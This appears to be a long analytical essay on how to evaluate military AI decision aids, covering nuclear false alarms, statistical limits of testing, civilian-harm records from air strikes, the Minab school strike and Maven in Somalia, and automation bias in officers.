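An exception is a program that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could check such a program in practical time. If it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, testing would take 16 days. A government might well consult a crisis aid about once a month, but supplying the test cases would be harder than finding the computing time. Testers would get through about 14 million inputs in 16 days, so somebody would have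 to write 14 million realistic crises and know the right advice for each.

Few military tasks need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that armed forces often accept less than airlines do, because a sophisticated system that sometimes fails may still protect its users from the enemy. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that a moderately reliable machine can reduce risk where people often fail, which is close to the argument for comparing aids with unaided staffs. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The statistical limits matter most where a single failure could start a war, and less for tasks such as recognising lorries, for which testers can easily collect 3,000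 labelled pictures.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

All these calculations assume that future cases will resemble the tests and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. An enemy can undermine both assumptions. Butler and Finelli explain that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out. A program gives a right or wrong answer to a given input, and its failures look random because the inputs vary unpredictably. An enemy who controls some of the inputs can therefore cause some of the failures.

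Suppose one in 1,000 ways of covering a rocket launcher fools a recognition program. If crews choose coverings at random, the program finds 999 launchers in 1,000. But if the enemy's engineers discover the covering that works, they will put it on every launcher, and the program will find none. The tester's 3,000 error-free trials are good evidence of how the program performs when crews aren't trying to fool it, but very little evidence of how it performs when they are.

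### When experience teaches

People learn reliably from experience only when the situation contains reliable cues and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. A radiologist gets all of this, while a general advising on war gets very little. Skill can also vary within a field. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. Even experts often fail to notice where their skill ends, so an intelligence analyst who often gets short-term questions right may feel just as sure about a distant war, on which feedback is slow and ambiguous.

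Misleading feedback can be worse than none. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would develop the disease. His predictions always came true because he was spreading typhoid with his hands, and every new case made him more confident.

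Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment "wicked" when the setting in which someone learns differs from the one in which she applies the lesson. The two can differ, for example, when she sees only some of the outcomes while learning, and a larger sample may not help if the difference is systematic. Warning officers learn mostly in peacetime but would have to use what they learned during a crisis. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, raises the same concern about AI systems trained on other crises, which may miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

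Simulation can provide some of the experience that people lack with rare events. Hogarth and colleagues report that people answered tricky probability questions quite accurately after watching simulated outcomes one by one. A duty officer could watch 10,000 simulated alarms and learn how few are real. But she would learn the base rate her instructor chose, and nobody knows the true one.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn more from a short record. They can examine the few events they have in much greater detail, and they can learn from events that almost happened or that they only imagine. An inquiry into one false alarm might establish who telephoned whom, which screens showed conflicting information and how long each check took. It can reveal many faults in the procedures, but a single case is a poor guide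 to how often such alarms will occur.

March and colleagues also see a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly. An armed force needs some agreement about the cause before it can rewrite its procedures. But its officers may settle on an explanation because everyone can accept it, and then change the wrong procedures.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

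On 9 November 1979 NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, warned of a large Soviet strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who had mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. Low tensions with the Soviet Union also made people sceptical.

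Accounts of these alarms differ on some basic facts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the 1979 alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The cause matters because better training might correct a technician's carelessness, but testing on a live system calls for a separate place to test, which NORAD did build. The Archive also describes a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when he heard that the warning was false. It dates the call to November 1979, but other sources place it in June 1980. The date matters for judging how close each alarm came to the President.

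The next serious computer failure came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off before officers had fully ended the alert.

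Hart and Goldwater attribute the error to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault in a test, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

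In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Messmer recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

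Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from accidental nuclear escalation, but we can't know what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do. He also relied partly on an assumption that the United States would begin an attack with more than five missiles. The assumption was sensible, but he had never seen an American attack, and an enemy who knew how he reasoned could have begun with only five.

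These cases show which faults can produce a convincing false warning and which checks caught them. A safety analyst could not learn this from the record of nuclear wars alone, because there have been none since 1945.

### What a near miss shows

Two official inquiries drew rather different lessons from the American alarms. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They thought the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, similarly assured Carter in a memo published by Time that ambiguous computer data would not lead to irretrievable actions. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) sounded more worried, writing in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international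 crisis".

Researchers have a similar disagreement about organisations that do hazardous work. High-reliability theorists study those that have few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres. They credit this record to training, backup systems and constant attention to small errors. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* presents near misses as early warnings that let an organisation repair a weakness before it causes an accident. On this view, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that the checks worked, and the repairs afterwards made the system safer.

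Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, tested this optimism against the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected and largely agreed with Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Sagan stressed that safeguards can cause accidents, and that organisations have reasons to hide errors or present them as successes. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a radar post in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba because its operators were running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, simulated data again caused a false warning.

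The later alarms support Sagan's point about safeguards. NORAD used the zero-filled messages to make sure that a real warning would get through, and the false warning of June 1980 was sent in those messages. The simulated attack of 1979 came from training or testing, which are also meant to make the system more reliable.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. The risk of accidental war depends on how often serious false alarms occur and how often people fail to stop one from starting a war. A near miss should raise our estimate of how often alarms occur and lower our estimate of how often people fail to stop them. Suppose a planner in 1978 expected one serious false alarm every twenty years and thought people would fail to stop one in ten. She would have put the annual risk of accidental war at 0.5%. GAO's list for 1979 and 1980 contains five alarms serious enough to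 bring in senior officers, or about three a year over the eighteen months the senators examined. To keep her estimate at 0.5%, the planner would now have to believe that people fail to stop only one in 600.

Five successes are far too few to show that. After n successes and no failures, Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected chance of success next time, if we start out knowing nothing. After five successes, this is six in seven. That is surely too low, because officers also had direct readings from some of the sensors and had dismissed many lesser alarms. But by the rule of three, they would need about 1,800 successes without a failure to establish a failure rate below one in 600, and two of the five cases involved the same chip.

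Sagan therefore has the better argument about how much confidence the record can support. The senators may still be right that war was not close. Nobody convened the final conference, which would have brought in the President, and several people would have had to make further mistakes for war to start. The best measure of a near miss is probably how many independent checks remained when somebody stopped it. By that measure, the chip failure was less alarming than it looked. It was also lucky that the chip produced random numbers, because officers could recognize the failure from them. The 1979 tape had no such sign, so the officers had to rely on the sensors.

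Near misses don't always make organisations more careful. Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) argues that near misses, in which chance helps to avert failure, are harder to learn from than obvious failures because managers may count a lucky escape as a success. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of a "complacency" about handling such alarms that disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers who were so good at dismissing false data would recognise a real attack that came after a burst of it.

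NORAD learned some specific lessons. It changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen showing what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false reports had not stopped. New faults may have caused the later reports, so they don't prove that the repairs failed, but they do show that the general problem remained.

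### Testing the parts

The strongest counterargument is that engineers can test most of a warning system without observing a nuclear attack. Satellites can detect space launches and practice missiles, radars can track the same rockets, and recognition programs can label thousands of pictures whose contents the testers know. These parts mostly deal with physical events, which are easier to predict than people. If the parts work and engineers understand how they fit together, the argument goes, we have good reason to trust the whole system.

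Testing components separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose a tester wants to show that a satellite and a radar together miss fewer than one launch in 10,000. Testing them as a pair would take about 30,000 trials without a miss. If they fail independently, showing that each misses fewer than one launch in 100 is roughly enough, and that takes about 300 trials of each without a miss.

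Assuming that the satellite and the radar fail independently reduces the number of trials needed, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability. To check that the two almost never fail together, the tester would need the 30,000 joint trials she was trying to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. For example, two recognition programs from different firms may both miss a launcher under the same snow-covered net.

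Parts can also pass every test while the connections between them fail. The satellites and radars worked correctly in November 1979 and June 1980. The chip that failed in June 1980 was in equipment that turned results into messages, not in the computer that analysed the sensor data. A safety calculation based on the sensors alone would have left out both failures. Component tests were still useful, because the sensors let officers discover the errors. The tests supported trust in the sensor readings, and the officers were right to prefer those readings to the processed warning.

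In another case, the sensors were right but the alarm was still misleading. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four real missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One flight path seemed at first to allow an impact in the United States. GAO's auditors thought such false indications could happen again, because no system can cover every exception. For a few minutes, the officers needed to know what the Soviet crew intended, which they could not have learned from any number of successful radar tests. An aid that recommends a course of action has to judge an adversary's intent for days or weeks, and most of its value depends on getting that judgment right.

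### Evidence that would settle more of it

Keeping better records would be the cheapest improvement. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no count of false data caused by its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought it might happen two or three times a year. A useful log would include every false alarm, its cause, and the checks that remained when someone stopped it. It would also record what the other sensors showed whenever one failed, so engineers could estimate how often failures coincide. These records would make the common failures measurable, though perhaps not the rarest.

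Armed forces could test people and aids together in simulators, with a mixture of attacks, harmless launches and computer faults. One crew would take decades to complete 3,000 trials, but 100 crews could complete 30 each. The trials would not be fully independent, because crews share the same training and software, and people who know they are in a simulator may behave more calmly than in a war. The results would still show whether crews miss attacks after a long series of false alarms. Some trials should include a team that plays the enemy and can change its methods after each attempt, and the results should include how many attempts the team needs to fool the aid.

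Researchers could also test whether skill carries over from common events to rarer ones. Raids on border posts happen fairly often, clashes between armies less often, and invasions seldom. If staffs recorded their aids' forecasts, researchers could combine the records of several countries and check whether the aids that best predict raids also best predict clashes and invasions. A strong relationship in both cases would be a reason for some trust in those aids' warnings of even rarer events. If the relationship were weaker for clashes and almost absent for invasions, a commander should give an aid's record on raids very little weight when it warns of nuclear attack.

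## What can be learned from strikes already carried out

Nuclear attacks are too rare to provide a track record, but air strikes are common. The United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks in Yemen in 2025, and by its own count hit 13,000 targets in Iran the following year. That many strikes would in principle be enough to measure an aid's errors quite precisely, and people who think aids improve through use expect to learn from them. But armed forces often don't find out who or what they hit, and they seldom learn anything about the targets they didn't strike.

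### What a record of strikes leaves out

Suppose an armed force watches 1,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. Using a decision aid, it strikes 60 people, of whom 45 are fighters and 15 are civilians. Investigators later prove that three of the dead were civilians, and the force counts the other 57 as fighters. It therefore calculates its accuracy as 95%, when the true figure is 75%. The record doesn't include the 55 fighters it passed over, so nobody can work out that the force found fewer than half of the 100 fighters.

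The 95% comes from counting everyone as a fighter unless they were proven to be a civilian. A more careful evaluator would report a range. If independent evidence confirmed that 30 of the dead were fighters and three were civilians, accuracy would be between 50% and 95%, depending on how many of the other 27 were fighters. If engineers retrained the software on the force's own record, they would be training it to classify 12 civilians as fighters, and it would then probably flag more people who resemble them.

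Researchers have studied this problem of selective outcomes most closely in courts. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) considers judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court learns whether a released defendant returns to court, but never what a jailed one would have done. An evaluator can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and criminal record, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. Similarly, a commander may spare a house because he saw a child's bicycle in the yard. The houses he spares then differ from those he strikes, even if the software gave them the same score.

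Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. In New York City, chance largely determined which judge heard a case. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour was known, and work out which of them a program would have jailed to match a stricter judge's rate. In their simulations, a program could have cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people.

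An evaluator could try the same method with strikes, checking which targets of the commander who strikes most readily an aid would have rejected. But targets aren't assigned to commanders at random, and the method provides no information about targets that every commander rejected. It also needs reliable outcomes for the targets that were struck. These may be harder to establish than in bail cases, where courts record whether a defendant turned up, because the evidence of who was in a house may be buried under the rubble.

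### What armed forces check afterwards

After a strike, US analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. They look at pictures to see what the weapon destroyed, judge whether the target can still function, and estimate the effect on the larger system it belonged to, such as an air-defence network. They can do much of this without checking whether the target list was right, so if a school was listed as a naval headquarters and a missile destroyed it, they may record that a naval headquarters was destroyed.

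Khan and Gopal (2017), two journalists, describe such a case in *The Uncounted*. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two houses in Mosul and posted the video online, describing the target as a car-bomb factory. The houses belonged to two brothers, and four members of their family died. Khan and Gopal also visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied about one in 157. They worked in only a few areas, so the gap may have been smaller across the whole campaign. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that the coalition had misidentified many of its targets.

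Civilian-harm reviews ought to catch such errors. American reviews have usually begun with an allegation. Staff check whether their forces struck the reported place on the reported day, look at the video and intelligence they hold, and accept the allegation if they think it more likely than not that civilians died. They have rarely visited the site or interviewed survivors.

The Nation noticed that US Africa Command used to end its press releases with nearly the same sentence, which said it assessed that no civilians had been harmed. In 2019 the command claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had not killed any civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that, on the same day, Amnesty International alleged that five strikes had killed 14 civilians.

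Changes in targeting rules can also distort the official count. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. Suppose new rules let officers treat any man at a roadblock as a fighter. Strikes on roadblocks that once counted as errors would then count as successes, and an aid that recommends such strikes would appear to have become more accurate.

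Software can also be right about what it detects and still contribute to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two farm labourers, and a third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. An engineer would count the detection as correct because there was a vehicle, and an evaluator who relied on the military's finding would also count the strike as correct.

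### How long corrections take

After the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, the US military took a second explosion at the scene as evidence that the car had carried a bomb, so the damage seemed to confirm its mistaken belief that the car was a threat. On 10 September, the New York Times published evidence that the driver was an aid worker. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the Pentagon admitted the error and said that the second explosion had probably come from a gas tank.

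Corrections took far longer after the two deadliest American strikes in Yemen in 2025, which hit the port of Ras Isa and a detention centre. The government acknowledged the deaths in a yearly report required by Congress, which became public in August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

| Strike | Civilian deaths the US accepted | Time until it publicly accepted them |
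|---|---|---|
| Mosul, 17 March 2017 | 105 | About ten weeks |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | 10 | 19 days |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April 2025 | 80 | About 16 months |
| Detention centre, Yemen, 28 April 2025 | 68 | More than 15 months |
| School in Minab, 28 February 2026 | None so far | Still waiting in late November 2026 |

A developer who updates an aid every 90 days would have released five new versions between the strike on Ras Isa and the report. The speed of a correction also seems to depend on who can reach the site. Kabul was full of journalists. The government acknowledged civilian deaths in three incidents in Yemen from 2025, all of which Airwars had referred to it. If outsiders find most of the errors, an aid used in places they can't reach will seem to make fewer errors.

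When the government accepted a case, its count was close to Airwars's. It accepted 80 deaths at the port, where Airwars found at least 84, and five in a strike on Sanaa, where Airwars found three or four. The two disagree mostly about the cases the government did not accept. Airwars documented at least 30 incidents in which the campaign killed civilians. Out of 1,000 strikes, about 0.3% killed civilians according to the official list and about 3% according to the Airwars list, so an aid's apparent error rate could differ tenfold depending on which list the evaluator used.

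Neither list shows how many labels were wrong. Ras Isa was a port, and most of the people who died there were port workers. If software labelled it a port, the label was correct. The mistake may have been in estimating how many workers would be present, or in judging that the target was worth their lives. An evaluator would need to know which before blaming or clearing the software.

### The school in Minab

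On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, when Iranian schools are open. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The local prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 pupils, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), while Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168.

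The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 builders seem to have finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website.

Outsiders worked out much of this quickly. For *US/Israel* (2026), published a week after the strike, Human Rights Watch reviewed about 40 public satellite images and confirmed that the school had a wall and a separate entrance. It also examined where the weapons had entered several buildings and concluded that they were accurate, guided weapons that had not gone astray.

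By 2019, at least one American analyst had noticed the changes and written a note about them, but the note was in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff use. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff reviewed the site several times and never corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

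Targeting officials also relied on satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because pictures that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. Newer pictures would solve the first problem, but officials might still not recognise the school.

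In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command's team of specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had not involved it. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. Staff can also ask for target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did for Minab.

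### The dispute over Maven's part

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who built the target lists over decades. He argued that AI would probably not have made their mistake, because a closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

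The officials who described the Pentagon's own inquiry to Bloomberg agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

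All of these claims could be true. People created the false entry, and Maven may have processed it as its maker intended. But if staff checked less because they assumed the software had already checked, the aid still contributed to the strike. To find out whether it did, investigators would have to establish what the staff would have done without Maven. The staff might well have kept the same wrong entry, but they would have struck fewer targets on the first day, and the school might not have been among them.

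Reports differ on what the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon could resolve the disagreement by checking its own records.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but we would also need to know how many it missed and how many of its flags were false. Many flags could be false, because far more sites on an old target list will probably have gained a wall or a gate than have become schools.

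Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials. It began in March, and they say it has been nearly complete for months. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release at the time. The causes had still not been officially stated on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on The Atlantic.

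Even the full report would describe only one wrong entry, so we still wouldn't know how many others there are. Auditors could estimate the number by drawing 300 entries at random from the target database and checking each against new pictures and public sources. If three were badly wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 1%, although with so small a sample the true rate could be close to 3%. At 1%, about 130 of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would have had entries as wrong as the one for the school.

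### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi has also made what seems to be the only published comparison of civilian harm before and after US forces introduced Maven. It covers Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017, and appeared in The Intercept and on the Airwars site. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven and 153 in the two years after. At least 25 civilians died in the first period and at least 79 in the second. About one in seven strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterward.

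The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. In the first period, each strike killed an average of 0.39 civilians. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise to 0.52 deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. The share went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine, or 14.1%) to just over one in five of 153 (about 31, or 20.3%), a difference of 6.2 percentage points. If the true risk had stayed the same, two samples of these sizes would still typically differ by 5.8 points (the standard error), and chance would produce a gap of at least 6.2 points more than a quarter of the time. The figures are compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about four points to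 a rise of about 17.

The difference in deaths per strike is also inconclusive. If each death were an independent event, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in five. One missile can kill a whole family, so deaths are not independent, and chance would produce such a gap more often than that. The risk per strike may still have risen, because a sample this small would often miss a real change. Having an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% would take nearly 600 strikes in each period.

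The growth in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but it has another likely cause. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

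The timing suggests that the new rules mattered a good deal. Amnesty counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the designation, a rate of about 45 a year. Subtracting these from the 64 that Airwars documented leaves about 30 for the earlier part of the period, or roughly 25 a year. On these figures, the rate had nearly doubled before Maven arrived, and then rose to about 77 a year. The calculation is rough because the two organisations may count strikes differently. Maven may have contributed to the later rise, since its purpose is to find more targets faster, but the looser rules were also still in force.

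The counts themselves are also uncertain. Common Dreams gives Airwars' minimum for all US action in Somalia since 2007 as 92 civilian deaths. That is fewer than the 104 in these four years alone, so the two tallies must follow different rules. For 2018, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 45 air strikes and between two and eight civilian deaths. Some entries rest on very little evidence. Airwars (2018) grades one allegation from October of that year as contested and the strike itself as a claim from a single source. In remote districts, strikes that hurt nobody may also go unreported, while those that injure children reach the local press, which would make strikes look more harmful on average than they were.

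The largest gap is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Suppose only 30 of the 153 did, and the other 123 harmed civilians at the old rate of 14%. Those 123 would account for about 17 of the 31 harmful strikes, leaving 14 among the 30 that used Maven, or nearly half. The comparison would show the same modest rise however the 31 were divided between the two groups. Strikes that used Maven could even have harmed civilians less often than before, if the looser rules had made the others worse.

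Shabibi is therefore right that these data contain no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is also accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The same comparison would be harder to make today because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, compared with 63 in 2019.

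### Records and trials that would tell more

The easiest remedy is to log which strikes used AI. For each strike, the log could include the software version, what the aid displayed, whether anyone changed it, and the date of the newest picture. That date alone might have led somebody to question the entry for Minab. An inspector could keep the log secret and publish only totals, such as how many aided and unaided strikes led to accepted claims of harm. However, commanders may use the aid mainly for their hardest cases, and the totals would then make it look worse than it is.

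A force can avoid that problem by running a new aid silently. The software receives the same pictures and reports as the analysts and records its answers, but nobody sees the answers until the analysts have decided. Evaluators can then compare the aid's answers and the analysts' decisions with the facts, including at sites that the analysts rejected. Since the aid can't influence any strike, nobody dies because of its mistakes, and it can't make its own predictions come true. But a silent trial can't show how analysts would behave once they could see the answers, and even a program that is more accurate than they are may make them careless.

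Both methods need ground truth, and random audits are the best way to get it. In the invented case at the start of this section, the force left 940 people alone, of whom 55 were fighters. If investigators chose 200 of the 940 at random and watched them for longer, they would expect to find about 12 fighters. They could then estimate that the force had missed between 30 and 85 fighters, whereas the ordinary record has no information on missed fighters. They should also choose some strikes at random for inspection on the ground. Among 20 of the 60 people struck, they would expect to find five civilians, while the official record lists only three among all 60.

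The strikes to investigate have to be chosen at random because the cases that come to light by themselves are unusual, and tend to involve many deaths or to happen near journalists. An audit of buildings is also much easier to defend than an audit of people, since nobody should be kept under drone surveillance just to improve a statistic. Some sites will be too dangerous to visit, and investigators should report those as unknown instead of counting them as correct.

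To learn whether an aid improves decisions, a force could introduce it in stages and draw lots to decide which units receive it first. Suppose half the units in Somalia had received Maven in December 2017 and the other half a year later. The looser rules would have applied to both halves, so a difference between them during that year would have been much better evidence of Maven's effect. All the units would have to record outcomes the same way, and those with the aid could not share its results with those still waiting for it. With only a few units, one unusually careful commander could still distort the comparison.

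People who expect the aid to save lives may object to making half the units wait, but an armed force can rarely equip and train everyone at once, and drawing lots adds no delay if some units have to wait anyway. People who favour limits have a weightier objection, that civilians near the targets would bear the risk of the trial without having agreed to it. A force should therefore start such a trial only after an aid has done well in silent testing. It could also begin by measuring outcomes that come before any strike, such as the wrong entries each unit removes from its target list, which would be far more numerous than civilian deaths.

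## Whether advice from a machine makes officers overconfident

A silent trial shows how often an aid is right, but not how its answers might change analysts' judgment, because the analysts never see those answers. Suppose an officer is 60% sure that a building is a command post, and she is right about such buildings 60% of the time. If using the aid makes her 85% sure and right 85% of the time, her added confidence is justified. If she becomes 85% sure but is right only 65% of the time, she is slightly more accurate but much too confident.

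People who worry that a machine's advice makes officers overconfident often treat three claims as one: that the advice makes officers more certain, that it makes them more certain than their accuracy warrants, and that the extra certainty leads them to use force when they would otherwise have waited. Any of these could be true without the next. Researchers have good evidence on a related question, whether people follow a machine's wrong advice, but much less on certainty and very little on the use of force.

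### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an officer to bomb a bakery because an aid labelled it a bomb factory (an error of commission), or to overlook a rocket launcher because the aid didn't flag it (an error of omission). The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. The same staff can do both, for example by accepting an aid's identification of every lorry but dismissing every warning of a raid.

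Officers' tendencies to trust an aid too much or too little should both get worse when nobody reports its errors. If the aid labels a bakery as a military target and the officer never learns of the mistake, she will remember the strike as a success and have less reason to check the next label. If she rejects a correct label, nobody strikes or visits the place, so she never learns that the aid was right. She may still hear a great deal about the aid's worst failure. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research finding that people distrust a system more after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Officers could therefore trust the same aid too little if they hear only of its spectacular failures, or too much if they hear of none.

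*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort, and people stop doing it when they never find errors.

Officers can miss more errors with a more accurate aid if they check it less. Suppose one aid mislabels 20 buildings in 1,000, and officers who have come to trust it check one label in ten. If a check always reveals an error, they miss 18. A worse aid mislabels 50, but officers who have seen it fail check eight labels in ten and miss ten. The number missed is the number of errors multiplied by the share of labels left unchecked, so officers miss more errors when that share rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

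Airport security partly solves the problem of missing feedback with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A headquarters could similarly plant known errors among an aid's labels, provided it removed them before anyone could act on them. Officers would then get quick feedback on their checking, even if they never learned the truth about most real targets.

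### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, people did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

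In most rounds, they then received advice from an adviser that Horowitz and Kahn described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. People could keep their first answer or change it. In some rounds, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

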